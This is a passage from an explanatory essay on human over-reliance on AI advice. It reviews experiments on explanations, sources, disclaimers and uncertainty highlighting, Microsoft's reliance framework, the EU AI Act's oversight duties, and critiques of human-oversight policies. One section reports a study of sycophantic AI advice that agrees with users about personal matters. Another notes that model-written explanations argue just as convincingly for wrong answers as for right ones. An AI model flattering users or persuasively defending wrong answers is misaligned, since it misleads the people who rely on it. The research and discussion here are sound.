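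All four groups then judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support. The people who had to contribute first judged the passages faster than those in the other AI groups, and their total time on both tasks was not significantly longer. But overall, participants correctly flagged only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages, or 49%. Making more effort at the start did not make people reliable at checking the passages. The experiment also provides little evidence about over-reliance in the sense used here, since nobody had to accept or reject the chatbot's advice while writing.

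### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help users notice a wrong answer, because the argument for it should contain a flaw. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, both, or neither.

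| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though participants still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. The rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong by intuition, such as whether the lungs or the skin have a higher percentage of water.

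The best design depends on how often the model errs. When half the answers were wrong, sources alone gave the highest accuracy, about 53%. If only 5% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 77% of the time with both features and 71% with sources alone. On these figures, sources alone are better only if the model is wrong more than about 43% of the time. As with hedging, that threshold is lower where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

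Explanations probably mislead because a language model can argue for either a right or a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong one was. Participants rated how well each explanation justified its answer, giving 5.52 out of 7 to explanations of right answers and 5.51 to explanations of wrong ones. Such explanations argue that the answer is right but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. They also satisfy curiosity. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65% of the wrong answers without explanations but only 28% of those with them.

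Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, and none planted by the researchers, differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Software that highlights contradictions might help, but it would also need testing on right answers, since none of their explanations contained a contradiction.

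Sources can help only the people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The quality of the sources also matters. Theta's sources often contradicted its wrong answers, unlike the sources that seemed to support wrong advice in Chanda's study.

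A model's written reasoning can also create misplaced trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study of people who could not verify a model's solution. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only a format called "dual explanation" made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its name suggests that it presents a case for and against the answer.

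### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research that found less over-reliance when explanations were easy to understand. The research treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People use an explanation to check an answer if that takes less effort than doing the task themselves.

The checking rule from the first section, *p · d · L > c*, makes the condition more exact. Suppose a model states that a supplier can end a contract with 30 days' notice. Reading the whole contract would take two hours, at a cost of $120, while reading the clause that the model quotes takes two minutes and costs $2. If 2% of such answers are wrong and either check catches 90% of the errors, the full reading pays only when an error costs more than about $6,700. Reading the clause pays from about $110. The explanation has made a check worthwhile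 for many contracts that nobody would otherwise have read. (It doesn't help if the error lies in another clause that the model missed.)

An explanation of why a headache is probably a migraine makes the diagnosis easier to accept but no easier for a layperson to check, because finding a flaw would take medical training. This may be why reviews report mixed results for explanations. Raees and Papangelis list studies in which explanations based on examples or on features of the data made no difference to reliance, and others in which explanations caused over-reliance.

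### Disclaimers and highlighted doubt

Most chatbots show a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs in a judge-advisor experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was right or wrong at random, and answered again.

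The disclaimer told users to verify the information because the model might lack context. The second design highlighted tokens the model had given a low probability. In the third, the advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so users had to work it out. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

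| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers reduced over-reliance most, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. If those increases are real, highlighting improves decisions only when the advice is wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements. For implicit answers, the threshold is about 30%. Few people would use a tool that unreliable. The increases could be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a real effect.

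The disclaimer is the only design that improved both figures. Bo and colleagues divide the share of right advice that people accept by the share of wrong advice that they accept, so a ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

That result is less solid than it looks, because it comes from two questions and the researchers compared this ratio twelve times across the designs, tasks and definitions of reliance. If no design had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. The disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars. With it, people fully adopted both bad estimates (21% of the time instead of 32%) and good ones (39% instead of 47%) less often.

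All the participants had to answer alone before they saw any advice, which is itself a forcing design. Someone who goes straight to the chatbot may react differently to the same disclaimer. Bo and colleagues also expect a standing notice to lose its effect as people see it every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) hypothesizes, based on earlier research on warnings, that disclaimers may also backfire because users take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the rest of the answer more.

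*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on sycophantic AI advice about personal matters and found that none changed how susceptible people were to the advice. A label that only disclosed that the adviser was an AI did not change people's view of it either. More detailed labels, which described what sycophantic AI does and how it affects people, changed how participants saw the system.

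The two studies may be compatible. A reminder to verify may be enough to make a reader recheck a logic problem she has just attempted. But someone whose chatbot has agreed that her sister treated her badly has nothing to verify, and the warning doesn't take away the pleasant feeling of having an ally. A company that had only asked users in the second study for their opinion of the system would have concluded that the detailed label worked.

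### Microsoft's goals for product teams

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* turns this kind of research into instructions for people who build products. Teams first assess how often their system errs, how hard the errors are to spot and what they could cost. One suggested exercise is to imagine the headline if users over-relied on the product. The teams then work towards three goals:

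- Give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, how it works, and what mistakes it makes and how often.
- Signal to users when they should verify an output.
- Make verification easier.

Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that the goals come from obstacles to appropriate reliance they saw in multiple studies. This is a sensible way to find goals, but it doesn't show that products that meet them cause fewer mistakes.

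Of these goals, easier verification has the best support, since accurate sources reduced both kinds of mistake in the experiment with Theta. The evidence for giving users a realistic idea of the system is weaker, because designs often attempt this with disclaimers, which have a mixed record. The traffic light that Qazi's team tested served the first two goals at once, so its benefit partly supports both.

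Uncertainty signals, like hedges, help most when they appear on wrong answers. The framework suggests highlighting tokens with a low probability, but this design made Bo's participants reject more good advice. A token can have a low probability even in a true statement, because the model could have phrased the statement in several ways.

Microsoft and Vorvoreanu's team both warn that such measures can backfire and that companies have to test them with users. The experiments above support this. The framework is also limited to products that draw their content from a reliable source, such as a company database. Users of a chatbot that answers from its weights have much less to check its answers against.

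### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

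Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should keep one reviewer from relying on the other without checking, as LoDuca did in *Mata*.

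The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose. High-risk systems include tools for selecting job applicants, scoring credit, prioritising emergency patients and helping judges research the law, along with AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. A general chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk, even when a patient asks it about a headache or a lawyer asks it for precedents. Article 14 would therefore not cover most of the people in the earlier cases, but it could cover endoscopists who use a certified detection system.

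The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

From 2 February 2025, a broader duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one under which the EU and its member states would only encourage companies to provide AI literacy. Companies should therefore check the amended wording of Article 4 before treating the original duty as current law. Training alone would be a weak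 safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the physicians in Qazi's study, who had received AI training.

Article 14 has a similar gap, because a reviewer who understands automation bias may still be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong. The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

### Oversight by people who cannot find the errors

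Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

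A caseworker might have to approve 60 automated benefit decisions a day, which leaves eight minutes for each, when recalculating one takes 40 minutes. She will approve nearly all of them, and if one is wrong, the agency can point out that a person made the final decision, so she takes the blame for an error that the agency gave her no time to find.

The courts' rule that whoever signs a filing must check it is much fairer, because looking up a case takes minutes. Holding someone responsible for checking makes sense when the check takes little effort and catches most errors. Otherwise, the duty mainly determines who gets punished for the errors that get through.

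One reply to Green is that an organisation can test its overseers before it deploys a system. It could plant errors in realistic cases and count how many the overseers catch, as Qazi's team did with physicians. It should also include plenty of correct outputs, so that it can count how many of those the overseers reject.

A test of whether reviewers catch planted errors has to be fairly large. If they catch 8 of 20, the true rate could be from 19% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. The result will probably be too favourable, because people look harder when they know about the test and when errors are common. Reviewers' ability may also change as they use the system, so one test before launch isn't enough.

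Green would accept much of this reply. He proposed that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public should be able to review that evidence. On this view, testing can also show that the oversight doesn't work. If an agency knows its reviewers catch 40% of errors, it can no longer blame the other 60% on their negligence. It has to give them more time or better tools, find a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention, such as software that blocks unapproved actions, or decide against the system.

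### Decisions with no known right answer

Every experiment and test described so far requires a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no such answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm approaching, and an AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the AI about the distance, but knowing that is almost no help in judging whether he decided well.

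Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities aren't. In a large world, people may not know all the options or outcomes, or even what they want. Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed much of the theory of rational choice under uncertainty, called it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds. Calibrating trust in an AI requires a standard of correctness to compare it with, which nobody has in a large world.

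The standard by which a user judges advice can also change during a conversation. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may start out caring most about money and end up caring most about free time. If the chatbot caused that change, her later satisfaction with its advice is poor evidence that the advice was good.

Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help with the earlier steps of a decision. A hiker choosing a path in fog could first ask whether speed or shelter matters more, and then whether to choose now or wait for the fog to clear. If a system only recommends a path, he can only accept or reject its answer to a question he might not have asked. In most human oversight, the overseer likewise approves or overrides a single output.

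The argument is right about what experiments on reliance leave out, but it applies to fewer decisions than it might seem. Nobody can tell from one patient whether a predicted 70% chance of surviving an operation was correct, but among 1,000 patients with that prediction, about 700 should survive, and a doctor can adjust her trust if only 500 do. Benk and Sokol would count this as a small-world problem because it is a gamble with known outcomes.

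Many large decisions that depend on personal values also involve factual questions. An elderly patient considering an operation has to weigh a longer life against months of recovery, and there is no objectively correct way to do that. She also needs to know whether she is allergic to the anaesthetic, because a wrong answer could kill her. Calibrated trust remains the right aim for the factual part of the advice.

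For the rest, Benk and Sokol suggest judging the process, for example by whether the options considered reflect the person's goals. They concede that this is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's decision a success after his injury. A process can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A chatbot that asks the patient about her goals influences her decision through its choice of questions. If none of them is about pain, she may not consider pain either.
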